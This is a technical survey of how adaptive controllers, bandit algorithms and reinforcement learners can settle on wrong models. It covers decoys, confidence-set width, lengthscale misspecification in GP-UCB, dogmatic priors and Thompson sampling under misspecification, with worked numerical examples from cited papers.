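Suppose the state of a machine, *x*, changes to *ax* + *bu* plus noise when the controller applies an input *u*. If the controller settles on the rule *u* = −0.5*x*, the next state is (*a* − 0.5*b*)*x* plus noise, so the data determine only *a* − 0.5*b*. If the true values are *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, a model with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.8 gives the same result, 0.5. No amount of data collected under this rule can distinguish the two, even though the best rule for each may be different.

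Mete, Singh and Kumar (2022), in *Augmented RBMLE-UCB Approach for Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems*, explain why the resulting error can only make the model underestimate the best achievable performance. Once a best-fit controller has settled, its model correctly predicts the performance of the rule in use. That rule is the best one under the model, but another rule may perform better on the real machine.

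The remedy, which dates from about 1980, is to bias the fit slightly toward models with a lower achievable cost. The learner minimizes its squared prediction error plus α(*t*) times the lowest running cost possible under the model. The weight α(*t*) grows without limit, but more slowly than the number of observations. If a model keeps mispredicting, its squared error grows in proportion to the number of observations and eventually outweighs the bias. Among models that fit equally well, the learner chooses the one with the lowest achievable cost. If it settles on a model that matches what it observes and whose lowest achievable cost is no higher than the true system's, its rule is optimal by the same chain of inequalities as before. *Optimism-Based Adaptive Regulation of Linear-Quadratic Systems* (2017) proves the corresponding result for controllers that choose an optimistic model from a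 confidence set.

### Decoys and self-identifiability

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out exactly when a greedy learner can get stuck. Their learner picks the model with the smallest squared error on all its data, then takes the best option under that model. In the basic version, a model is a list of average payoffs, one for each option. The learner knows a finite class *F* of possible models that includes the true one, so realizability holds throughout.

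A decoy for the true model is another model in *F* whose best option is not truly best but has the same average payoff under both models. Suppose the service knows that route A succeeds 60% of the time and that X succeeds either 50% or 80% of the time. If X actually succeeds 80% of the time, the model with X at 50% is a decoy, because its best option is route A and it correctly predicts A's 60% success rate.

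An inferior option is self-identifiable if knowing its exact average payoff is enough to show, given *F*, that it is not the best. A problem is self-identifiable if every inferior option is. If the service knew that the success rates of A and X add up to 1.40, it could learn from trips on A alone that A succeeds 60% of the time, and therefore that X succeeds 80% of the time and is the better route. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo show that a problem is self-identifiable exactly when the true model has no decoy in *F*. If an inferior option's true payoff does not rule out that it is the best, then some model in *F* gives it the same payoff and makes it the best option, and that model is the decoy.

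The main theorem assumes normally distributed noise with variance 1. There are *K* options, and the learner starts with *T*₀ trials that it did not choose. Let Γ be the smallest nonzero difference between an option's true average payoff and its payoff under any other model in *F*. If there is no decoy, the greedy learner's expected regret after *t* rounds satisfies

E[Regret(*t*)] ≤ *T*₀ + (*K*/Γ)² · O(log *t*),

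whatever the initial trials were. If there is a decoy and the learner starts with one trial of each option, then with some probability *p* > 0 it chooses the decoy's option in every later round. Its expected regret is then at least

E[Regret(*t*)] ≥ (*t* − *T*₀) · *p* · (payoff of the best option − payoff of the decoy's option).

This grows in proportion to time. By the theorem, *p* is at least e^(−O(*K*/Γ²)), where Γ is now measured from the decoy instead of the truth.

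To prove the upper bound, Slivkins and colleagues suppose that the learner has tried an inferior option many times. Its observed average payoff is then within Γ/2 of the true mean, so any model with a different payoff for that option fits worse than the true model. The best-fitting model must therefore have the right payoff for the option, and self-identifiability implies that the option is inferior under that model too. The greedy learner then stops choosing it.

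The lower bound relies on two unlucky events. The initial trial of every option other than the decoy's must give a payoff close to the one the decoy predicts, and the running average of the decoy's own option must stay close to its true value forever. If both happen, the decoy remains the best fit and the learner never tries anything else. The events are independent because they involve trials of different options, so the probability that both occur is the product of two positive numbers.

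For two options and a gap of 0.30, the guaranteed probability would be about 1 in 4.5 billion even if the constant hidden in the formula were 1. The actual risk can be much larger. In the delivery example, a greedy service that starts with one trip on X gets stuck on A if that trip fails, because a rate of zero is closer to 0.50 than to 0.80. It also gets stuck if the first trip succeeds and the next one fails. Together, these outcomes have a probability of 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.36, and other sequences add to the risk.

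Decoys are common. Slivkins and colleagues prove that nearly every problem has one in discretized versions of several standard families, including problems whose payoffs are linear in an option's features and problems whose payoffs only have to change gradually from one option to the next. For example, suppose an option is a number *a*, such as a price, and its true average payoff is 0.80 − (*a* − 0.50)². The best choice is 0.50. The curve 0.64 − (*a* − 0.10)² is a decoy because it peaks at 0.10 and has the same height there as the true curve. Choosing 0.10 earns 0.16 less per round than choosing 0.50.

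The exceptions mostly involve learners that see a different situation each round, such as a different customer. If payoffs are linear and the situations vary enough, a learner can work out the whole model by following any one policy, and there are no decoys. Variety does not help much if the only assumption is that payoffs change gradually, because the learner can then infer little about distant choices from data about one.

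When a greedy learner succeeds under self-identifiability, its success owes little to greediness. Slivkins and colleagues show that any algorithm succeeds under this condition if it avoids options that its data have already shown to be inferior. A greedy learner is guaranteed to succeed only on problems that hardly require exploration.

### From single choices to whole episodes

The theorem extends to episodic reinforcement learning, in which the learner follows a policy for a whole episode, sees what happens along the way, and starts again. A model gives a probability for every combination of reward and observations under each policy. The greedy learner picks the model that makes its data most likely, then follows that model's best policy. A decoy must match the true model's probabilities for everything the learner sees under the decoy's policy, and that policy must be worse than the best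 one.

Observing more than the final outcome makes it harder for a model to be a decoy. Suppose a van has a 60% chance of crossing the bridge and then a 50% chance of getting through the market. A model that swaps the two chances still predicts the correct 30% success rate for deliveries, so the service cannot detect the error if it sees only whether parcels arrive. If it also sees where vans get stuck, the error soon becomes obvious, because 40 vans in 100 fail at the bridge and the model predicts 50.

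If there are no decoys, expected regret again grows only logarithmically with time. If there is a decoy, and the initial data contain a certain number of trials of every policy, the greedy learner still has a positive probability of following the decoy's policy forever. The proof assumes that there are finitely many models and policies and, as in the basic version, that the true model is in the class. It also assumes a fixed limit on how many times more likely an outcome can be under one model than under another, so no model can assign zero probability to an outcome that is possible under another.

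### How decoys affect an optimistic learner

All these theorems are about greedy learners, and a decoy that traps a greedy learner does not necessarily trap an optimistic one. By definition, the highest value any plan has under a decoy is lower than the true value of the best plan. So whenever the confidence set contains the true model, the most favourable model in the set predicts a higher value than the decoy does. With X at either 0.50 or 0.80, the optimistic service chooses X from the start, and it abandons X only if a run of failures leads it to exclude the true rate.

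Under coverage, an optimistic learner can also choose a decoy's option because another model in the set overrates it. The results are then evidence against that other model. The learner cannot settle on the decoy itself while the true model remains in the set.

If the set contains only the decoy, optimism does not help. The service is certain to take route A from the first delivery and never leave it, whereas the greedy learner got stuck only after an unlucky trip or two. But excluding the truth does not always trap the learner. The service still tried X when the true rate was 0.95 and the interval stopped at 0.90. The learner is trapped only if the set excludes the truth and no model left in the set makes a better plan look attractive enough to try.

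*No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2019) shows how an optimistic learner can reach this position through the data it collects. The paper studies GP-UCB, an algorithm that searches for the highest point of an unknown curve by always measuring where the upper end of its confidence interval is highest. The width of the intervals depends on a lengthscale, the distance beyond which a measurement at one point gives little information about another. In practice, the learner usually has to estimate the lengthscale as it goes.

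In an example from Berkenkamp and colleagues, the curve is almost a straight line except for a single bump, which contains the highest point. From measurements away from the bump, the learner infers that the whole curve is smooth and has a long lengthscale, even though its initial assumptions favoured short ones. Its confidence intervals therefore become narrow even at the bump, where it has taken no measurements, and exclude the true curve. GP-UCB keeps measuring near a lower peak at the other end. Averaging over many plausible lengthscales does not help, because nearly all of them are too long. Berkenkamp and colleagues restore the guarantee by gradually shortening the lengthscale regardless of the data. This widens the intervals again and eventually makes the learner look elsewhere, but it requires some extra exploration.

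## How much doubt must a learner keep for its errors to be corrected?

A wider confidence set is more likely to contain the truth, but it also keeps the learner trying bad options for longer. For an option tried *n* times, the interval is the observed average plus or minus √(η/*n*), where the designer chooses η. The interval misses the true average with probability at most 2e^(−2η). The 95% intervals for route X had η = 1.84.

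The table shows the effect of a larger η when route A is known to succeed 60% of the time and the service has no records of X.

| η | Chance that one interval misses the truth | Failures in a row before the service abandons X | Chance of that opening run if X succeeds 65% of the time | Trips needed to exclude X if it succeeds 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.84 | at most 5% | 6 | 1 in 540 | 185 |
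| 5 | at most 0.009% | 14 | 1 in 2.4 million | 501 |
| 13.8 | at most 2 in a trillion | 39 | 1 in 6 × 10¹⁷ | 1,382 |

In this example, the chance that an unlucky opening run makes the service abandon X permanently shrinks roughly like e^(−2.9η), while the number of trips wasted on a bad route grows only in proportion to η. The total chance of abandoning X is higher, because other unlucky sequences can also cause it. With η = 1.84, the average loss from this mistake is at least 92 deliveries in the first million and 920 in the first ten million.

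### Intervals that stay too narrow

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves that this happens to any learner whose η stays constant. It studies customers who together act like one learner, each choosing between two products after reading all earlier reviews. Each customer gives each product a score inside that product's interval and buys the one with the higher score. Customers may be optimistic, pessimistic, random or inconsistent in how they pick scores within the intervals.

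By the main theorem, the probability that no customer ever buys the better product is at least e^(−O(η)), where O(η) means at most a constant times η. This probability also depends on the number of initial reviews and on Δ, the difference between the products' true averages. Each purchase of the worse product loses Δ, so the expected regret after *T* customers is at least Δ · *T* times that probability, and it grows in proportion to *T* however small the probability is.

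Like the proof about decoys, this proof combines two pieces of bad luck. First, the better product's initial reviews are poor, so its average starts below some level *q*₁. Second, the worse product's average never falls below a higher level *q*₂. If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are more than two initial interval half-widths apart, the top of the better product's interval lies below the bottom of the worse one's. Nobody then buys the better product, so its average doesn't change. The worse product's interval only narrows with more reviews, so its bottom stays above the top of the better product's interval.

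Both events have a positive probability. The number of initial reviews is fixed, so there is always some chance that they are bad enough. This chance shrinks exponentially as η and the required shortfall grow. The second event concerns infinitely many averages, but Banihashem and colleagues show that its probability is at least proportional to the distance between *q*₂ and the worse product's true average. The two events are independent, so their probabilities multiply.

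The theorem requires about 1,300 initial reviews per product if η is 1.84 and both true averages lie between 0.3 and 0.7. With fewer reviews, a similar result holds, except that a limited number of customers may buy the better product before everyone abandons it.

Banihashem and colleagues also prove an upper bound for customers who always use the top of the interval:

Regret(*T*) ≤ O( *T* · e^(−Ω(η)) · Δ(1 + log(1/Δ)) + η/Δ ),

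where Ω(η) means at least a constant times η. The first term is the expected loss from abandoning the better product by mistake, and the second is the cost of testing the worse one. Exponential dependence on η is therefore the best that a general lower bound could show, although the constants in the two results differ.

The formula also explains why UCB1, a standard optimistic bandit algorithm, widens its intervals with the logarithm of time. A permanent mistake can add as much as Δ · *T* to the total regret, so its probability has to fall about as fast as 1/*T*. Since the probability falls exponentially in η, making η proportional to log *T* is enough. The regret is then of order (log *T*)/Δ. For a million deliveries, the natural logarithm of *T* is 13.8, the largest value in the table.

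In simulations, the two options had average payoffs of either 0.55 and 0.45 or 0.51 and 0.49. Banihashem and colleagues ran each rule 1,000 times for 1,000 rounds and recorded how often it chose only the worse option from a given round to the end. These failures were common, and they became more frequent as the rules went from optimistic to greedy to pessimistic. Larger values of η made failures rarer but did not eliminate them, and the team extended those runs to 10,000 rounds to make the failures easier to see.

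Only some decisions have to be optimistic. If a random fraction *q* of customers uses the tops of the intervals and the rest score the products anywhere within them, the second term of the bound grows from η/Δ to η/(*q*Δ), and the first does not change. The optimists supply enough reviews of the better product that eventually even a pessimist's score for it is higher than any score the worse one can get. With one optimist in twenty, the regret from testing may be twenty times as high, but it does not grow in proportion to *T*. If *q* is constant and η is proportional to log *T*, regret grows only logarithmically.

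### When the width depends on an assumption about smoothness

When a learner searches a curve, a larger η may not be enough, because the width of the intervals also depends on how smooth the learner assumes the curve to be. In the earlier example of a nearly straight line with one bump, the learner assumed too long a lengthscale, and its intervals excluded the bump. GP-UCB also assumes a limit *B* on the curve's norm, a measure of its size and complexity, and a limit that is too low has a similar effect. In one experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues gave GP-UCB the correct lengthscale but set *B* to 0.25 when the true norm was 4. The intervals were too narrow to encourage any exploration, and the search did not converge to the highest point.

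The A-GP-UCB algorithm relaxes both assumptions over time. At step *t* it divides the initial lengthscale by a growing function *g*(*t*). It also multiplies the initial limit on the norm by another growing function, *b*(*t*), and by *g*(*t*)^*d*, where *d* is the number of settings being tuned. The factor *g*(*t*)^*d* is needed because the same curve can have a larger norm under a shorter lengthscale. Each class of curves then contains all the earlier ones, so once the true curve is included it stays included.

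The regret bound has two parts. Until the class contains the true curve, each step can add up to 2*B* to the regret, where *B* is now the limit the true curve satisfies. After that, the usual bound for GP-UCB applies, but with the wider intervals. Functions that grow more slowly make the first phase longer, while faster growth increases the regret bound in the second.

Suppose the initial lengthscale is ten times too long. If *g*(*t*) is the natural logarithm of *t*, the algorithm needs about 22,000 measurements before its lengthscale is short enough. If *g*(*t*) is √*t*, it needs only 100, but the regret bound for a common type of smooth curve then grows faster than *t*, so it guarantees nothing. For that type of curve, halving the lengthscale multiplies the bound on how much there is to learn by 2^*d*, where *d* is the number of settings. With ten settings, that is a factor of about 1,000.

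Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore let the designer set a budget for exploration, such as a total regret of *t*^0.9, which is about 500 after 1,000 steps. Whenever the regret estimated under the current assumptions falls below the budget, the algorithm widens the class. On the curve with the bump, the algorithm found the peak in tests with ten random starts. A standard method that averaged over plausible lengthscales overestimated the lengthscale by a factor of about two and got stuck. A more aggressive widening rule also found good settings but kept exploring and never settled on them.

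The extra exploration does not always find anything. When Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned four settings of a program that classifies handwritten digits, all the methods soon found good values. The standard methods then repeated the same measurements, while A-GP-UCB kept exploring without finding anything much better. No finite set of measurements can rule out a narrower bump between them, so there is never a point at which the data justify ending A-GP-UCB's widening of the set of possible functions.

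In *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters*, Ziomek, Adachi and Osborne (2024) reduce this drawback by keeping the long lengthscales while adding shorter ones. At each step, their algorithm, LB-GP-UCB, picks the lengthscale with the smallest regret bound, given how often it has already used each one. Short lengthscales have faster-growing bounds, so it picks them less often. The algorithm drops a longer lengthscale only if a shorter one leads to much better measurements than the longer one can explain.

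For a fixed *g*, the regret bound for A-GP-UCB is larger than the bound for a learner who knows the right lengthscale by a factor of order *g*(*T*)^*d*. For LB-GP-UCB, the factor is of order *d* · ln *g*(*T*). With five settings (*d* = 5), 250 steps and *g*(*T*) = √*T*, *g*(*T*)^*d* is about 990,000 and *d* · ln *g*(*T*) is about 14. These are ratios of worst-case bounds with constants left out, so real differences should be far smaller.

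In tests on two materials-design problems, the two standard ways of estimating the lengthscale got stuck on poor designs. A-GP-UCB did well on only one of the problems, while LB-GP-UCB did well on both. LB-GP-UCB assumes a known noise level and a single lengthscale that suits every setting. Ziomek and colleagues describe learning the noise level together with the lengthscale as an open problem.

### Is a small weight on the truth enough?

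The learner that averaged over lengthscales gave the short ones some weight, but too little to affect its choices. In general, a Bayesian planner that averages over models multiplies the reward each model predicts by that model's probability, so an unlikely model may have almost no influence. An optimistic planner lets any model in its set determine the plan, however improbable that model is.

Banihashem and colleagues prove, by averaging, that a service that always takes the route with the higher expected success rate may never try the other. If its beliefs give two untested routes average success rates of 0.60 and 0.50, and the true rates are drawn from those beliefs, then with probability at least 0.10 it never tries the second route.

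This follows from the expected difference between the two rates, which starts at 0.10. New data can move it up or down, but its average over all possible data stays at 0.10. In any run where the service eventually tries the second route, the difference at that moment is zero or negative. The runs where it never tries the second route must therefore contribute at least 0.10 to the average. Since the difference cannot exceed 1, these runs have a total probability of at least 0.10.

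That planner ignores the value of information. AIXI takes it into account, but still gets stuck in the earlier example from *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. The dogmatic prior in that example starts from a mixture ξ that gives some weight to every computable world. It then adds the world ν, which matches ξ except that it punishes any departure from a chosen computable policy π. The new prior is

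ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. Let *h* be any history in which the agent has followed π. Since ν(*h*) = ξ(*h*), the posterior probability of ν is

½ν(*h*) / [ ½ν(*h*) + (ε/2)ξ(*h*) ] = 1/(1 + ε).

The probability of the history cancels out, so with ε = 0.01 the agent's belief in the punishment stays at 99% for as long as it follows π.

Suppose rewards are scaled so that the best possible value is 1. Departing from π has value 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. AIXI therefore follows π as long as the expected value of doing so is more than ε.

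How much probability a learner must give the true model depends on what its other models predict about a trial. Suppose the service has 10,000 deliveries left, route A succeeds 60% of the time, and X may succeed 80% of the time, which would gain 2,000 deliveries. If the only alternative is that X succeeds 50% of the time, 100 trips will almost certainly reveal which is true, and they lose about 10 deliveries if X is worse. The trial is then worthwhile if the probability that X is good exceeds about 0.5%. But if the alternative is that the first trip on X closes the depot for good, the service could lose 6,000 deliveries, and that probability must exceed 75%.

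An optimist would try X whether or not X is ruinous, so it would correct a false belief that X is ruinous but would be ruined if the belief were true.

### Credible sets and posterior sampling

An optimist can lose this protection if it builds its set from probabilities. A common choice is a 95% credible set, built by adding models from most to least probable until their total probability reaches 95%. If the service assigns 99% probability to the model in which X closes the depot, the set contains only that model. An optimist using this set takes route A forever, just like the Bayesian planner.

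A set based only on how well models fit the data, like the one Osband and Van Roy use, would keep both. But a learner cannot keep every model that fits, because if it considers all conceivable worlds, almost any untried action will have a huge reward in some world that its data cannot rule out. Sunehag and Hutter's guarantee for optimistic agents relied on a finite list of worlds for this reason. Some prior assumption has to limit the set, and the learner's protection depends on that assumption not excluding the true world.

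Banihashem and colleagues show that credible intervals have the same weakness as intervals with a constant η. If customers ignore a fixed fraction ζ of probability at each end, the earlier theorem applies with η of order ln(1/ζ), plus a term that depends on the strength of their prior beliefs. Cutting off 2.5% at each end therefore leaves a fixed chance of permanent failure. To make η grow like log *T*, the learner has to shrink ζ like a power of 1/*T*. For a million decisions, ζ must be on the order of one in a million rather than one in forty.

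Posterior sampling needs no cut-off, because a model with a probability of 1% still determines the plan about once in every hundred draws. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that the method's value converges to that of the optimal policy in a general class of worlds with randomness. If the agent can also recover from its mistakes, its regret grows more slowly than time. The lower the probability of the true model, the longer the learner may wait before trying that model's plan. The rare draws are essential, because the failure theorem applies again if a designer forces every sampled value to stay inside intervals with a constant η.

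### Wrong beliefs without a dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior is artificial, since no sensible designer would put almost all the probability on a world designed to penalize exploration. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) shows that a learner with ordinary beliefs can also get stuck. A firm chooses its advertising effort *x* in each period and observes sales *y* = α + β*x* plus random noise. It starts with a normal prior that rules out no values of α and β, and updates correctly. If effort costs *x*²/2, the best choice is *x* = β, so the firm sets *x* equal to its current estimate of β.

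Suppose the true values are α = 10 and β = 10, but the firm's estimates are 26 and 8. It chooses *x* = 8 and expects sales of 26 + 8 × 8 = 90. The true average is also 10 + 10 × 8 = 90, so the firm's sales don't reveal the error. It earns 58 per period when it could earn 60. A whole curve of other wrong estimates would also correctly predict average sales at the *x* they lead the firm to choose.

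Random noise keeps changing the firm's estimates, and therefore its effort, but these changes may not be enough to reveal the true slope. The firm learns about the slope only when its effort differs from its past average. If the difference is small, the new data barely change the estimate, so the next difference tends to be small too. Each difference is roughly the previous one multiplied by a random number that averages 1. Such products tend to shrink. For example, a factor of 1.5 followed by one of 0.5 leaves 0.75 of the original.

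Kaji and colleagues prove that the total information about the slope stays finite. For almost every true value of the slope within the firm's range of possible efforts, the estimate converges to a wrong value with probability 1. They simulated 2,000 firms with the same prior, centred on the true values. After 5,000 periods, the estimates had essentially stopped moving and lay very close to the curve of decoys. About 56% of the firms overestimated the sales they would make without advertising, and 44% underestimated them. Kaji and colleagues also apply the result to automated bidding and pricing systems that maximize each period's payoff separately.

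The firm's posterior can still include the true slope when its best estimate is wrong. The firm gains only a limited amount of information, so the posterior always keeps a positive width, and if the true values are drawn from the prior, its 95% interval contains the true slope 95% of the time. But the firm acts only on its best estimate and never uses the width of the interval. The theorem does not cover an optimist that adds a bonus proportional to its standard error, because it requires the action to change smoothly as the variance approaches zero. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so the bonus does not change smoothly there.

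Planning ahead does not by itself prevent incorrect learning. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) extends the result to decision makers who value information but discount future payoffs. Incorrect learning still occurs under an optimal policy, for essentially all parameter values that meet the paper's conditions. Decision makers who stop gathering information are acting reasonably by their own standards, because the discounted benefit of learning more is smaller than the payoff they would give up to learn it.

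A decision maker with infinite patience can do better by continuing to experiment until it learns the true values. If the total reward it loses by experimenting grows more slowly than time, its long-run average is the same as if it had known those values from the start. UCB1 also achieves this on separate options, by widening its intervals with log *T*.

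## What happens when no model the learner can represent is true?

Continued experiments and wider intervals help only if the learner can represent the truth. Suppose route X succeeds for 90% of morning deliveries and 40% of afternoon deliveries, route A succeeds for 60% at any time, and half the deliveries fall in each period. The service's model has a single success rate for each route. The service tries X at all hours, finds that it succeeds 65% of the time, and uses it for everything. More trips on X only make that estimate more precise. Sending morning parcels by X and afternoon parcels by A would succeed 75% of the time, which is 100 more successful deliveries per 1,000.

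Bayes' rule multiplies each model's probability by how well that model predicted the latest outcome, so a model that starts with probability zero stays at zero. A purely Bayesian agent therefore never gives weight to a process outside its starting set, as Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) point out in *Which misspecifications persist*. Likewise, a confidence set drawn from a fixed class of models can never include a model outside that class. To fix the service's model, someone has to add the time of day to it.

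*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) distinguishes doubt about which model in a set is true from doubt that any of them is. A confidence set expresses only the first kind of doubt. It shrinks as data accumulate, so the learner appears more certain even if every model in the set is wrong.

### Self-confirming and Berk-Nash equilibrium

Economists use two equilibrium concepts to describe where such learning can settle. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) studies one of them, in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens along the path of play but may be wrong about situations that never arise. A single learner that has settled on a decoy is in this position, because nothing it observes contradicts its model.

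Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, drop the requirement that beliefs be correct about the actions taken. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the learner's strategy is optimal given its beliefs, and its beliefs put all their weight on the models that fit best. Misfit is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average amount by which the log-probability of the outcomes is higher under the truth than under the model. If rewards have normal noise with a variance of 1, the misfit of a model *M* is

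misfit(*M*) = Σₐ (share of rounds in which the learner takes *a*) · ½ (true average of *a* − *M*'s average for *a*)².

Each action's share of the data depends on how often the learner takes it, so a change in the learner's behaviour can change which model fits best. An action it never takes contributes no data, so the model's prediction for that action can be arbitrarily wrong without affecting the fit.

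In an example from Esponda and Pouzo, a seller can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so average revenue is 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one. The seller believes that sales equal *a* − *b* × price plus noise, with *a* between 33 and 40 and *b* between 3 and 3.5. Only *a* = 42 and *b* = 4 match the true averages, and both values are outside the ranges the seller considers possible.

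If the seller always charged 2, the best fit would be *a* = 40 and *b* = 3. This model correctly predicts sales of 34 at the low price, but predicts sales of 10 at the high price, for a revenue of 100. The seller would therefore switch to charging 10. If it always charged 10, every best-fitting model would predict a revenue of more than 50 at the low price, and the seller would switch back.

The only equilibrium is to charge 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other. The best fit is then *a* = 40 and *b* = 10/3, which predicts revenue of about 66.7 at either price, so the seller has no reason to prefer one. The fitted model overestimates sales at the high price, predicting 6.7 instead of 2, and slightly underestimates them at the low price. Occasionally charging the high price costs the seller about 1.3 per period on average.

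Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the learner's class contains the truth, every Berk-Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming. The learner can then be wrong only about actions it does not take, and trying those actions would expose the errors. The seller, by contrast, tries both prices forever and stays wrong about both.

*Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) extends the definition to sequential decisions, the setting closest to a learned world model. It weights the misfit by how often the learner visits each situation and takes each action there. In one example, a worker does not realise that she is more likely to be fired when jobs are scarce. She becomes too pessimistic about finding work and accepts wages that are too low.

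### Three regimes under Thompson sampling

Learning can settle at an equilibrium, but it may not settle at all. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) analyze Thompson sampling, the bandit version of posterior sampling. In their basic case, the learner has two actions and two models, neither of which has to be true, and rewards have normal noise with variance 1.

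Call the models *M*₁ and *M*₂, where *M*₁ recommends action 1 and *M*₂ recommends action 2. Each time the learner takes an action, the logarithm of the odds on *M*₁ changes on average by

½ [ (*M*₂'s error about that action)² − (*M*₁'s error about that action)² ].

The data therefore favour whichever model comes closer to that action's true average. In the examples below, the true averages are 0.5 for action 1 and 0.8 for action 2, so each use of action 1 loses 0.3.

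| Regime | *M*₁ predicts | *M*₂ predicts | Action 1's data favour | Action 2's data favour | Long-run loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.7 | *M*₁ | *M*₂ | 0 or 0.3, depending on luck |
| One model dominates | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.7 | *M*₂ | *M*₂ | 0 |
| Self-defeating | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.4, 1.2 | *M*₂ | *M*₁ | about 0.155 |

In the self-confirming regime, taking the action that is best under a model increases support for that model. Action 1 raises the log-odds on *M*₁ by 0.04 per use, and action 2 lowers them by 0.12. The probability of *M*₁ tends to grow when it is above 75%, because the learner then takes action 1 often enough, and to shrink when it is below 75%. The learner eventually settles on one action, and which one can depend on early luck. If it starts with even odds, it has about an 18% chance of ending up on action 1 and losing 0.3 per round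 from then on, according to an approximation that treats the changes in belief as many small random steps.

The name can mislead, because the data do not really confirm *M*₁. *M*₁ predicts an average of 0.6 for action 1, but the learner gets 0.5. The learner keeps *M*₁ because *M*₂ predicts 0.2, which is further off. Dai and colleagues prove that both possible outcomes are Berk-Nash equilibria, but in this example neither is self-confirming in Levine and Fudenberg's sense.

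When one model predicts both actions better, the learner's belief converges to it whichever actions the learner takes. In the example, the loss per round goes to zero because *M*₂ also ranks the better action first. But a model can predict both actions better and still rank them in the wrong order. If *M*₁ predicted (0.8, 0.75) and *M*₂ predicted (0.1, 0.9), *M*₁ would be more accurate about both actions, but the learner would settle on action 1, the worse one, and lose 0.3 per round.

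In the self-defeating regime, each action produces evidence for the model that recommends the other, so the learner never settles on either action. Action 1 lowers the log-odds on *M*₁ by 0.075 and action 2 raises them by 0.08. These changes have to cancel out over time, so the learner takes action 1 in about 52% of rounds (0.08/(0.075 + 0.08)). Its average loss is therefore about 0.155 per round, even with unlimited data.

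Dai and colleagues apply their results to a seller who considers two demand models that share the same wrong estimate of how strongly customers respond to price. If the seller underestimates the response, sales at a high price can be lower than both models predict, which favours the model that recommends a low price. Sales at the low price can then be higher than both predict, which favours the other model, so the seller keeps changing its price although demand is stable. If the seller overestimates the response, it eventually settles on one price.

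Endless switching among all the models becomes less likely as their number grows. Dai and colleagues show that if the directions of the evidence are random and symmetric, the probability that *m* models can balance is 2^(1−*m*), or 1 in 512 for ten models. More often, the learner drops some models and either settles on one or switches among the few left.

### Optimism with a set based on relative fit

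Suppose an optimistic learner starts with both models in its set and permanently removes one when the data are 20 times as likely under the other. This test measures only how well the models fit relative to each other. With the self-confirming pair, optimism nearly always works. The learner starts with action 2 because *M*₂'s value of 0.7 for it is the highest that either model predicts, and the data from action 2 favour *M*₂. With the pair in which *M*₂ dominates, the learner starts with action 1 because *M*₁ predicts 0.9 for it, but the results count against *M*₁, and the learner usually switches to action 2.

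The optimistic learner does worse with the self-defeating pair. *M*₂ predicts 1.2 for action 2, which yields only 0.8, so the learner usually removes *M*₂. *M*₁ correctly predicts 0.8 for action 2 but predicts 0.9 for action 1, so the learner then takes action 1 forever. It loses 0.3 per round, about twice the loss under Thompson sampling.

A small change to the self-confirming pair can make the optimist settle on the worse action too. Let *M*₁ predict (0.75, 0.3) and *M*₂ predict (0.2, 0.7). The optimist starts with action 1 because *M*₁'s 0.75 is the highest predicted value. Action 1 yields 0.5 on average, so *M*₁ is off by 0.25 and *M*₂ by 0.30. *M*₁ fits slightly better, and if the rewards always matched their average, the learner would remove *M*₂ after 218 rounds. It would then stay on action 1 and earn 0.3 less per round than it would from action 2. *M*₂ is much more accurate about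 action 2, with an error of 0.1 against 0.5 for *M*₁, but the learner never tries action 2 and so never collects the data that would show this.

When two models fit almost equally well, noise often determines which one is removed first. Under the same small-step approximation as before, the learner removes *M*₂ in about 57% of runs and *M*₁ in the rest. Requiring stronger evidence makes the outcome worse. If the learner waits until the data are a million times as likely under one model as under the other, the chance of removing *M*₂ rises to about 78%, because with more data the learner is more likely to identify the model that fits action 1 better. Requiring stronger evidence helped in the earlier examples with separate options, but here no model in the set is true, and the extra data come from the wrong action.

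### Absolute fit and the empty set

An absolute test compares each model with the data, regardless of how well the other models fit. For example, the learner could reject any model whose prediction for action 1 lies outside the 95% interval around the observed average, which is ±1.96/√*n* after *n* rounds. If the observed average is 0.5, this test rejects *M*₂ after 43 rounds and *M*₁ after 62. By then the learner has lost about 19 units of reward, but it has learned that neither model is right. The relative test never reveals this, because one of the two models always fits at least as well as the other. Osband and Van Roy's confidence set has the same limitation, because it always contains the best-fitting model, so it is never empty.

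Under realizability, the designer can choose an absolute test that rejects the true model with probability at most δ. An empty set therefore means that either the data were unlucky or one of the assumptions is false. The class may lack the true model, the noise may be larger than assumed, or the world may have changed since the learner collected its early data. The designer has to find out which of these happened. The learner also needs a fallback rule for choosing actions, because with no models left it cannot compute an optimistic value for any plan.

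Some methods measure a model's misfit instead of only detecting it. In control engineering, *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification* (2025) looks for the smallest set of disturbances that would let a model reproduce the recorded data. It proves that this set never gets smaller as data are added. If the set keeps growing, the model is leaving more and more unexplained.

An absolute test also rejects models whose errors do no harm. In the example where *M*₂ dominates, following *M*₂ leads to the right action, but *M*₂ predicts 0.7 for that action instead of 0.8. After 385 rounds of action 2, the 95% test would reject *M*₂ even though following it loses no reward. Almost any simplified model eventually fails such a test, so it makes sense to allow for some error.

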